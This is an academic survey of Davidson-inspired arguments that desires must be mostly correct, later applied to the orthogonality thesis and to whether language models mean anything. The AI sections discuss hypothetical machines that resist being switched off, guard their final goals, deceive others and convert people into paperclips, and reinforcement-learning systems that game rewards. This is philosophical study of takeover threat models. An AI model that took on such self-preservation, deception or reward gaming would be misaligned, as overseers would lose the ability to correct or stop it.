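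Myers would object to the 1.4 in the second row. The player does not act on it, but the figure means that she counts a likelier win as a point in favour of unnerving her opponent. Myers thinks the player may see nothing in favour of unnerving her. A Humean can reply that the player wants to win only as a means to improving, so winning has no value of its own and the 1.4 disappears. Myers then asks whether she would also see some value in every possible way of acquiring the skills. If not, the Humean must find a further desire behind her desire for the skills, and Myers doesn't see how this could go on forever.

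The series need not go on forever. The Humean can stop at a desire with a more exact content, such as a desire to get better at chess by honest play. Or the series may end with something like a desire to be free of pain, where any way of ending the pain does seem to have something in its favour. Myers admits that Humeans can interpret the example in their own way. He also sees a danger of arguing in a circle, since he cannot recommend his account of desire simply because it makes Davidson's argument work. His answer is to widen the circle by asking readers to judge the account together with the theory of value that comes with it.

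### Can goodness cause anything?

In that theory, evaluative properties (Myers calls them normative properties) have to be causes. The child and the adult can triangulate on the cruelty of an act only if the cruelty causes both of their responses, as the table did. People might also align their values without such a cause, and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that they do so by a kind of implicit bargaining. But Myers points out that bargainers are not trying to get anything right, so there is nothing for them to triangulate on.

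Myers models his theory on Davidson's account of the mind in "Mental Events" (1970), which also underlies Davidson's remarks on the artificial man. On that account, thoughts are events in the brain, but nobody can sort them by content using physics. Davidson called it anomalous monism because it allows no strict laws connecting kinds of thought with kinds of physical event. Myers calls his own view of value anomalous naturalism. It is naturalist because the physical properties of things determine their evaluative properties, and these evaluative properties are ordinary causes. It is non-reductive because nobody could define them in physical terms. In the summary of a 2019 paper in York University's list, Myers adds that reasons still have an objective authority that extends to all possible agents.

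To make this work, Myers has to show that evaluative properties matter to what their bearers cause. Davidson thought that one event causes another however anybody describes them, so if a cruel act outrages a bystander, something cruel caused her outrage. But this doesn't show that the act's cruelty made a difference. If someone breaks a window with a stone that was a birthday present, a birthday present broke the window, but its having been a present made no difference, whereas its weight did. Cruelty has to matter to the outrage as the weight mattered to the window's breaking. There is some reason to think it does. Tormenting a cat and mocking a stammer have little in common physically, yet people respond to them in much the same way, and their cruelty explains why.

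Myers also has to show that the property doing the causing is still fully normative. Blackburn could agree that cruelty causes outrage but deny that the reason not to be cruel causes anything further. Myers concedes that it is hard to believe a property could influence people as other causes do and also have authority over them. He replies that Davidson's theory of the mind raises similar worries and that philosophers still take it seriously. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because nearly everyone believed that thoughts explain actions before Davidson offered a theory of how they could. Blackburn and Myers, by contrast, disagree about whether reasons against cruelty explain anybody's outrage.

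Much of Myers's case rests on the weaknesses of rival theories. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks there are truths about reasons but that reasons are not causes. He thinks people discover these truths by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Myers objects that Scanlon has no account of what gives these judgments their content, and so can't limit how far people's judgments might differ to begin with or explain why adjusting them should bring people closer to the truth. Other philosophers hold that people construct reasons out of their own attitudes, which Myers thinks leads to extreme relativism.

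Myers (2025), in *Actions, Normative Reasons, and Causes*, also criticises followers of Aristotle, such as Philippa Foot. In 2020 he had asked whether they could find a single form of life that all possible agents share. In the 2025 paper he argues that facts in favour of an action help to cause some people's beliefs about what to do, and so some of their actions. He adds that Davidson's 1995 essay could have made the case more convincingly. Even if all the rivals fail, their failure only gives philosophers a reason to hope that values are causes and is not evidence that they are.

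### Pins, sociopaths and slavery

Ludwig doubts that people respond to goodness and badness in the way they respond to tables. Suppose a woman sees a man sticking pins into someone. According to Ludwig, she responds to the pricks and the pain, and she judges the act wrong because she also accepts a principle against causing needless harm. An interpreter could recognise her word for "wrong" from the way it guides her conduct, and could do the same just as well among people with very different principles. If so, interpreters do not need to share most of their normative beliefs with the people they interpret. Davidson could answer that children learn the word from cases long before they have any principles. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the cases teach them to recognise wrongness or only pain.

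Ludwig also imagines a group of sociopaths who settle on an island and raise sociopathic children. Over several generations, the group loses most of its moral words. Ludwig argues that visitors could interpret the islanders without great trouble but would share few normative beliefs with them, apart from beliefs about prudence and good reasoning.

The exception matters because Myers does not need the islanders to be moral. In a 1995 paper, which York University also lists, he argues that Davidson's conception of desire shows that some values are objective and universal, but not that any are "agent-neutral". An agent-neutral value gives everyone the same reason. For example, the badness of pain would be agent-neutral if everyone had a reason to prevent anyone's pain. The claim that each person has a reason to avoid their own pain is universal but not agent-neutral, and the islanders presumably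 accept it. Their example shows that an agent could have largely correct desires about food, shelter and injury and still not care what happens to anybody else.

Fergestad (2026), in *Triangulation and Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the idea that people learn values by triangulating. When a child condemns a father who beats his son, adults praise the child at once, without first teaching a neutral description of the beating and then adding that it is bad. But Fergestad thinks triangulation is too general an account of how people use moral words. "Justice" and "care" each apply to very different things, which may have no single feature in common, as Ludwig Wittgenstein said of games. In that case, Fergestad argues, a causal chain from one kind of object explains little about how people learn either word. This objection does not seem fatal to Myers's view, since people also learn "game" from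 very different activities and are usually right about which activities are games.

The dispute over slavery is a harder case. Slavery's defenders and opponents both claimed to be thinking well about justice, and Fergestad, who follows the philosopher Cora Diamond here, regards their moral outlooks as irreconcilable. Suppose some of the defenders learned the word "just" partly from a social order that included slavery. If whatever they responded to was thereby just, Myers loses the objectivity he wanted. If it was not, then a whole community can learn a moral word from the wrong examples, and agreement between child and adult does not guarantee that they are right.

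Fergestad also points out that when two people judge how a third person behaves, they risk misunderstanding her if they ignore what she says. This could help Myers, because the defenders of slavery could keep their view of justice only by ignoring what enslaved people said about it. But to hold this against them, Myers would need the principle that everyone affected deserves a hearing. That is already a moral principle, and two people can triangulate without following it.

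### The taste of the stew

Hurley agrees with Myers that Davidson kept the Humean theory of motivation and gave up the Humean account of pro-attitudes, but they disagree about what he replaced that account with. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson said that someone who wants to improve the taste of a stew could naturally express the desire by saying, "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." Ludwig takes this as evidence that Davidson was a Humean who thought such judgments only express desires. In *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe*, Hurley takes the same passage to mean that the judgment is part of the desire.

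On this reading, a desire has two parts, as a belief does. A man who believes that it is raining holds it true that it is raining and is disposed to take an umbrella. A cook who wants to improve the stew holds that improving it is desirable and is disposed to reach for the salt. The disposition explains how the desire can move her to act. The desire is correct if her judgment that improving the stew is desirable is true, and incorrect if that judgment is false.

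Hurley (2002), in *A Davidsonian Reconciliation of Internalism, Objectivity, and the Belief-desire Theory*, used this idea to solve a well-known puzzle about moral judgment. Many philosophers want to accept all of the following claims.

- Moral judgments can be objectively true.
- Someone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it.
- Beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire.

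It is hard to see why moral judgments motivate if they express beliefs, or how they could be true if they express desires. On Hurley's reading of Davidson, a person who sincerely calls something desirable expresses both a desire for it and a belief about a matter of evaluative fact.

To explain what makes such a belief true, Hurley says that people justify one end by appealing to others. The cook can defend her wish to improve the stew by saying that her guests will enjoy it, and she can then defend her wish to please them. If she learns that the guests like bland food, the first desire should disappear, just as a belief disappears when someone finds good evidence against it. Hurley sees no need for evaluative properties that cause anything. He cites Davidson's warning, in "Objectivity and Practical Reason" (2000), against confusing objectivity about values with realism. Myers replies that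 Davidson was only warning against treating values as objects that must be located somewhere.

Hurley also thinks that the cook's desire involves triangulation, because she takes other people's reasons into account when she judges the stew worth improving. Myers answers that people can influence one another's desires in many ways without triangulating on anything. He seems to be right, since the man who prefers nuclear war might defend each of his ends by appealing to the others, and a group of such men might encourage one another. Hurley explains how a desire could be incorrect, but mutual support among ends doesn't show that most of them are worth having.

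Davidson's own examples also count against the idea that every desire includes a favourable judgment. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he wrote that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in. Myers takes this to show that a pro-attitude need not include a normative belief. Hurley, however, allows for exceptions, since he claims only that desires include such judgments other things being equal.

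### Desires as appearances of value

The man with the paint can might find that drinking the paint looks good to him, although he knows that it isn't. In *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), the philosopher Graham Oddie argued that to want something is for it to appear good. Something can appear a certain way to a person who has made no judgment about it, or who has judged that it is not that way. In a familiar illusion, two equal lines end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and one line still looks longer even to someone who has measured both.

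Oddie's view allows an infant with no concept of goodness to want milk, because the milk can seem good to her without her judging that it is. It also fits the fact that people care more about their own toothache than about a stranger's. Oddie compares this with the way nearby things look larger than distant ones, so a difference in how much two people want something need not mean that either is wrong.

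He also held that values are real and help to cause desires, which brings him closer to the original argument about rain than Myers is. If an apple's goodness makes it appear good to the girl, her desire is accurate for much the same reason as her perception that it is red. But Oddie faces the same questions as Myers about how goodness could cause anything. Craving also regularly makes cigarettes look good to smokers, so he needs a way to distinguish appearances caused by value from those caused by nicotine.

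David Velleman had already questioned a step that many of these philosophers take. In "The Guise of the Good" (1992), he argued against the idea that anyone who wants something must regard it as good. Believing that it is raining involves treating this as true. But people also treat a proposition as true when they imagine it or assume it for the sake of argument, and they make no mistake if it is false. A false belief is a mistake because believing, unlike imagining, involves trying to be right about what is true. Similarly, a person who wants something treats it as something to be brought about, but it does not follow that the person is trying to be right about what is good, or has failed if the thing is bad. Velleman thought that desire aims only at what can be attained.

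He supported this with examples of people who want things they see no good in. Someone in despair may want to smash the crockery because doing so is pointless. Anscombe had considered Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good", and suggested that Satan could still see some good in evil, such as the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman found this reading unconvincing because it makes Satan too fond of the good. His objection applies most directly to Hurley and Oddie, who find something favourable in each desire. Myers can accept that a few desires are perverse, because his claim is only about a person's desires as a whole.

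### Wanting worthless revenge

The accounts differ most clearly over a desire that its owner rejects. Suppose that Ruth's colleague Daniel published her research as his own ten years ago, and she still wants to see him humiliated. She also judges, correctly, that his humiliation would be worthless, because it would not give her back her career or deter anyone else, and she doesn't expect to enjoy it.

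| | What her desire is | Is it incorrect? | Must most desires be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | A pro-attitude that has failed to follow her normative beliefs | Yes, it is a lapse | Yes, if most normative beliefs are true and desires usually follow them |
| Hurley | A disposition to bring about the humiliation, together with a judgment that it is desirable | Yes, because the judgment is false | Only if most such judgments are true |
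| Ludwig | A preference that has some weight in her choices | No | No, since basic desires are neither correct nor incorrect |
| Oddie | An appearance that the humiliation would be good | Yes, it is like an illusion | Only if such appearances usually come from real value |
| Velleman | An inclination to bring the humiliation about | No, because wanting it is not an attempt to get its value right | No |

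Hurley has to say that Ruth holds Daniel's humiliation to be desirable and also judges it worthless. He could easily say this if she thought revenge had some value but other things mattered more. But she sees no value in it, and by Hurley's account her reasons should have ended the desire. He could treat Ruth as one of his exceptions, but then he needs another explanation of what is wrong with her desire. Oddie has less difficulty, because we don't expect an illusion to vanish when a person sees through it.

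Ludwig can say that Ruth's judgment expresses another preference, perhaps not to live with a grudge. Ruth might protest that revenge would be worthless even if she stopped minding the grudge. A Humean can answer that she is using her present preferences to judge that situation too. Ludwig can even call her desire mistaken in a limited sense if she wants revenge only for something she thinks Daniel did, and he did nothing. But if she has her facts right, Ludwig sees a conflict between two preferences and no error in either.

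Myers has to explain why a desire that has not responded to Ruth's judgment in ten years still belongs to a system that aims to get such matters right. He says this is a problem for anyone who thinks people can act against their better judgment. It is not really a problem for Ludwig, who never attributes such an aim to Ruth's desires and can say that an unwelcome preference was stronger.

If Ruth is wrong and Daniel's public disgrace would be just and useful, Myers, Hurley and Oddie would instead call her desire correct and her judgment mistaken. So none of them merely measures her desires against her own opinions. By the same reasoning, a person whose desires all agreed with her normative beliefs could still want the wrong things if those beliefs were false.

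Myers therefore needs both parts of his argument to be strong. Suppose that seven in ten of a person's normative beliefs are true, that seven in ten of her desires follow her normative beliefs, and that the two are independent. Then only 49 in 100 of her desires follow a true belief and are correct for that reason. In *Davidson's Meta-normative Naturalism and the Rationality Requirement*, Myers (2021) argues that rival realists have trouble explaining why people act on their normative judgments as reliably as they do, and he cautiously suggests that Davidson's naturalism has a better chance of explaining it.

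Myers's most promising examples are desires about pain. A burn causes a child to want the pain to stop, and pain seems bad in itself, so what causes the desire is very close to what makes it correct. Other people can see the burn, and they respond to her cry in much the same way. Humeans can reply that a sensation is painful partly because the person feeling it wants it to stop. If so, the badness comes from the desire and cannot have caused it. Even if Myers is right about pain, most of what adults want is much further from any such cause, as are Ruth's wish for revenge and the chess player's ambition.

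## Whether a capable machine could have mostly wrong goals, 2012–2026

If most of an agent's desires must be correct, then a very intelligent machine with its own desires should want mostly the right things. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that it might not. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this assumption the orthogonality thesis, which is now its usual name.

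### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom claimed that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On his view, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The word "nearly" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom adds that engineers who knew how to build an intelligent machine might still find it hard to give it the goal they intended. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a stronger version, in which an intelligent agent has no extra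 difficulty pursuing a goal just because the goal is strange. For example, if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many.

Neither version implies that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the name misleads readers into taking "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and concluding that a machine with good goals would be a rare accident. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. To show that a capable machine could not have mostly wrong goals, an argument from Davidson would have to refute even this narrower claim.

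Bostrom notes that the Humean theory of motivation supports his thesis, because if beliefs alone never move anyone to act, no amount of knowledge will by itself give a machine better goals. But he thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A machine might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh whatever its beliefs moved it to do, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. It might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. Bostrom suggests calling such a machine an "optimization process", a more neutral term than "cognitive system".

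### What Davidson's premises imply

Bostrom does not cite Davidson, who died nine years before the paper appeared. The following argument against the orthogonality thesis is inferred from Davidson's premises, but Davidson did not make it himself.

1. If a machine has goals of its own, and not just goals that its designers have for it, those goals are desires.
2. A machine has desires only if it also has a large network of beliefs and other desires, which an interpreter could work out.
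3. Any agent with such a network has largely correct desires.
4. So no machine has goals of its own that are mostly wrong.

Philosophers dispute the claims behind all three premises. The first depends on Davidson's demanding idea of a goal, under which a chess program does not want to win. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, prefers a less demanding one, under which attributing a goal to a system describes a pattern in its behaviour. Many machines have goals in this sense, and nothing in Davidson's work suggests that such goals must be good. The second premise depends on holism and, in Davidson's version, on the claim that thought requires language and a history of conversation.

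The third premise is the most doubtful. Davidson's argument for shared values establishes at most that people who understand each other want many of the same things. Humeans deny that desires can be correct at all. Among philosophers who think desires can be correct, Myers comes closest to showing that most desires must be.

Some recent writers on AI do cite Davidson. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) lists his "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" among its references. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses radical interpretation at some length, but uses it as a model for finding out what an AI system believes and wants.

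### A machine that wants only paperclips

In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became powerful enough, it would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Suppose such a machine is still running an ordinary factory, and Kurt's interpreter visits to work out what it thinks and wants. The machine rejects wire that snaps when bent and moves its stock indoors before rain. After catching a supplier in a lie, it starts counting the boxes itself.

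She has to credit it with many beliefs about steel, weather and suppliers, and by the causal premise most of those beliefs will be true. She also has to credit it with desires.

| What the machine wants | Do people want this too? | Does the machine want it for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap wire rather than expensive wire of the same quality | Yes | No |
| Honest reports from its suppliers | Yes | No |
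| Not to be switched off or destroyed | Yes, they want to survive | No |
| As many paperclips as possible | No | Yes |

Bostrom would expect this overlap, because he argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means (the instrumental convergence thesis). Almost any agent can achieve more if it survives, keeps its present final goals, reasons better, and has better technology and more resources. So the interpreter will find much that is familiar in the machine, as Davidson predicted.

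The overlap in desires does little to protect anyone. Lillehammer distinguishes two ways in which desires can converge. Harry and Andy might each want pickled eels for himself, or they might both want Harry to have them. The machine and its neighbours converge in the first way, since each wants steel and electricity for itself, and this makes them rivals. Similarly, the machine wants honest reports about its own stock but has no objection to deceiving anyone else.

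Whether most of the machine's desires are correct depends on how we judge desires for means. If it is correct to want a means whenever it actually serves the end, then the machine's desires for wire, honest reports and survival are all correct, and only its desire for paperclips is wrong. On this view, a poisoner who wants to kill an uncle, and so wants a clean glass and a steady hand, also has mostly correct desires. But if a means is worth wanting only when the end is, all four of the machine's desires are wrong. One bad final goal can then make thousands of other desires wrong, and the machine is a counterexample to the third premise unless something rules it out.

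Davidson might try to rule out the paperclip machine by appealing to basic values, on which he expected enlightened people to agree. Lillehammer points out that "basic" values could be those from which a person derives other values, general values rather than particular ones, a large share of a person's values, or the core values that an interpreter most needs in order to make sense of a person. He thinks the last of these fits Davidson's holism best. The desire for paperclips is basic in the first sense, but an interpreter does not need to share it. She can explain nearly everything that happens in the factory by using what she and the machine have in common. The machine's treatment of people raises questions of fairness, justice and social welfare. Lillehammer adds that Davidson regarded these as remote from the values that make someone an agent, and expected less agreement about them.

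### Three conclusions about the machine

An interpreter who takes Davidson's remarks about chess programs seriously may decide that the machine has no desires, because its aim never competes with another final aim and never fades, and because it cannot explain what is good about a paperclip. The argument from Davidson would then not apply to the machine. It could still be dangerous, just as a heat-seeking missile can destroy an aeroplane without wanting to. Bostrom allowed for this when he said that a machine might have nothing like beliefs or desires.

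She may instead decide that the machine has many correct desires and one ruinous one. Some concern for people would not make such a machine safe. Suppose it cares about people for their own sake and values each life as much as a million paperclips. The world's eight billion people are then worth 8 million billion paperclips to it. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a mountain-sized heap of 100 million billion paperclips. The machine would sacrifice everyone alive for a tenth of that heap. An argument about how many of an agent's desires are correct cannot rule this out, because the harm depends on the strength of each desire.

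A forum essay, *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, reaches a similar position without Davidson's theory of content. It argues that any agent pursuing a goal must judge the value of the steps towards it, but can take the final goal as an axiom without ever justifying it.

The boldest conclusion is that the paperclip machine could not exist. To reach it, a follower of Davidson would have to show that nothing could plan so well without beliefs and desires, and that an agent's strongest final desires must be among its correct ones. Davidson showed neither. He imagined a robot that could look after itself without thinking, and he accepted that an interpreter could find grave errors in anyone. His premises therefore leave the machine possible, though they may change how people should describe it.

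### Which things count as paperclips?

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) argues from different premises that a superintelligent machine may well be ethical. He cites Daniel Dennett and calls himself an heir of Quine's pragmatism, but he does not cite Davidson.

Petersen begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. Do staples count? What about clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they snap at once? Does something count if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has already turned all the paper and people into "paperclips"? Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its final goal.

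It seems impossible for a machine to correct its own final goal, for a reason that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects the goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answers that a machine can seek coherence by making its goals and beliefs fit together better. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

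Petersen then tries to argue from coherence to ethics. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Sharon Street's similar character, Hortense, books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes her to show that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate successor with the same goals. The machine would see that it is itself a successor of its designers, and that their goals are connected with everyone else's. To make its own goal coherent, a machine built to make paperclips would have to take all these goals into account, and so would make useful paperclips. Petersen thinks that taking all these goals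 into account is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives this outcome a probability of only about 30 per cent. He concedes that the argument fails for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. He wonders whether a real mind could have such a simple goal, since a goal may get part of its content from the many possible means to it. Here he comes closest to Davidson, but he offers the idea only as a possibility.

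The step from the designers' goals to the machine's own is the weakest in the argument. A son can understand why his parents wanted him to be a dentist without wanting to be one. The machine, too, may learn what its designers wanted and treat this as one more fact about them. Petersen could answer that a machine still working out its final goal has no settled goals that could conflict with theirs. But it must already have some reason to count their goals when working out its own, and coherence does not give it one. Petersen acknowledges that someone who wants to maximise suffering could have perfectly coherent plans.

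### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who do not cite Davidson either, argue that the usual case for fearing a superintelligent machine equivocates on "intelligence". Its first premise is that such machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon find the first plausible only for general intelligence like that of humans, and the second only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. People can reconsider their goals, and sometimes change them and act accordingly. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with greater general intelligence could not do the same.

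They illustrate this with a much improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To become dangerous, the program must think beyond the board and realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can realise such things could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström, who also does not cite Davidson, answers that the program can consider the idea without accepting it, just as intelligent agents reject the false idea that the moon is made of green cheese. If by "better" the program means "leading to more wins", it will deny that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when the number of wins is the same. An interpreter following Davidson would question this translation, since a word that applied only to whatever produced wins would not mean "better". But Häggström's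 argument does not depend on this translation. He also allows that the program might understand that killing people reduces the world's happiness and still ask why it should care.

He makes the same point about paperclips. A machine deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips must compare the two goals by some standard, and while it is deciding, that standard is still the number of paperclips. It will usually find that changing its goal would mean fewer of them. It might change if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and promised a huge number in return.

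The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström replied that if it did, paperclips were never really its final goal. He admits that this is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of this kind. He also admits that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on, but he doubts that there are. Myers's theory offers something similar to such truths, but only for agents with pro-attitudes, so a defender of orthogonality could again reply that the machine has none.

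*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. Häggström could answer that his machine decides whether to keep its goal while it still wants paperclips. Even if the paper's argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine could drop its goal without being irrational, and the next goal might be no better.

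*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis and uses the word "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Müller and Cannon count that ability as part of general intelligence. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but engineers still need to know whether a machine that gets better at planning will also get better at judging its goals.

### Knowing what is right and not caring

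Dung thinks that Müller and Cannon misunderstand the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine could write excellent papers on ethics without wanting to follow their advice. People do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like the human drives for food and oxygen, which nobody loses through reasoning.

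Dung also considers the argument, which Häggström took seriously, that a machine that knew the moral truth would have to act on it. Its premises have support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments always motivate. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then, with no reluctance, turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists would have to say that its moral judgment was not sincere, but they could not rule out that a machine would behave this way.

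Dung does not cite Davidson, but his reply works equally well against the argument from Davidson's premises. If nothing counts as a desire unless it belongs to a largely correct set, then a machine with mostly destructive aims has no desires, but it may still do everything people feared it would do.

Dung also finds some support for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a reward that engineers have defined. Engineers can train systems to be very good at earning almost any reward, including the score in a video game. Some systems have collected points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as their designers intended. If the reward determines a system's final goal, which is plausible only on Dung's thin idea of a goal, then skill and goals vary independently in these systems.

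*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from animals. It argues that an organism's intelligence and values develop together, because what it learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and so it calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic". Bostrom had already used evolution to argue the other way, saying that intelligent aliens would probably care about food, injury and their young because they too had evolved, but that a machine need not care about any of these because it had not. The comparison with animals is more relevant if machines can acquire broad abilities only by pursuing certain kinds of goals. Dung leaves open whether engineers could produce all of a superintelligent machine's abilities using any reward they chose. If they could not, training would limit the machine's goals, but the limits might have nothing to do with what is worth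 wanting.

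## What language models mean and believe, 2021–2026

Engineers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, they give it the beginning of a text, such as a Wikipedia article, and it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. They then adjust the model slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on enough text, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. In the second stage, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the model produces several answers to a question, people rate them, and the engineers train it to produce answers like those people preferred. Many models now also receive images, and some can use search engines, run code or send emails.

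Triangulation requires a shared cause and a partner who responds. Davidson never discussed language models, so looking for these two things at each stage is an inference from his account.

| Stage | Is there a shared cause? | Does a partner respond to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text | Rain caused people to write about rain, but only their words reach the model | No, the passage continues in the same way whatever the model predicts |
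| Ratings | The rater and the model share the question and the answer, but seldom the thing they concern | Yes, though a rating may show only what the rater liked |
| Images with text | Yes, if a dog in a photograph prompted somebody to write "dog" | No, the writer has usually finished before training begins |
| Conversation after training | Sometimes, as when a user and a model have the same picture | Yes, but a standard model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next |

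Training supplies parts of Davidson's triangle at different times and seldom all of them together. Captioned photographs may be enough if the triangle only has to single out what a word is about, but probably not if it also has to provide the concept of objectivity. When a model predicts the wrong next token, the engineers' algorithm corrects it, and the model need not have any idea that it was wrong.

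### Sita and the bat

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words mean nothing because the model intends nothing by them. In one of their examples, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. She believes it is the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call her statement false. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means here, even though none of her listeners recognises that intention.

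They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. A sound or a mark has no meaning by itself, and different communities use the same one differently. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. The speaker's intention has to settle which conventions she is following, though she need not be aware of it. It is enough that her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

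Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model cannot have even such undemanding intentions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which often do not match units of meaning. It then gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the word means the animal or the equipment. Because training rewards only the prediction of tokens, any beliefs the model acquires would be about tokens, not bats.

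The point about codes is true only before the first layer of the network. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that each layer changes a word's code using information from the words before it, so "bat" soon has a different code after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. They also deny that we can infer what a system represents from what its training rewards. Evolution rewards leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some matters because that helps them do so. A model might likewise track facts about bats because this helps it predict words.

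Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that any set of numerical codes has endless possible interpretations. But so does any pattern of activity in Sita's brain, so they need to explain what connects her concept with bats. Davidson would say the connection comes from her having dealt with bats in the company of other people. A model trained only on text would have no such connection, but that is not Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reason for excluding it. They do not appeal to Davidson, and he could not have used intentions as a separate source of meaning, because he thought an interpreter has to work out attitudes and meanings together.

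To explain how people can learn so much from outputs that are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example of Putnam's, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail shaped like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail, but only by pretending that a speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that people pretend in the same way with a chatbot, and sensibly choose the reading most likely to teach them something. On this view, an interpreter can follow the principle of charity with complete success even though there are no beliefs or meanings to discover. The ant is a poor comparison in one respect, because its trail is a single accident. A chatbot gives relevant answers to thousands of questions, which is not accidental, and, as Davidson said of Turing's machine, somebody's knowledge must lie behind those answers.

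### Borrowed words

Other philosophers think that this knowledge gives the model's words their meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) about Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved incompleteness, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its words from such people too, since its training text consists of words with histories of use.

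Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is not using the name to talk about the emperor, so they conclude that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. The example shows that giving a name to something new can break the link with earlier speakers. It is less clear that keeping the link requires a separate intention, and a model that uses "Napoleon" in sentences about Waterloo has not obviously broken it. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would have to be very slight, and they see no clear argument that a model could not have it.

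In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) dispense with intentions. They warn against assuming that theories of human reference fit machines, and propose that a system's term can refer to the main source of the information associated with it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, if a famous boxer was the main source of the information a model associates with the name, the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to giving each name a single bearer. Cappelen and Dever could let the conversation help pick out the bearer, but then the main source in training would no longer determine the bearer by itself.

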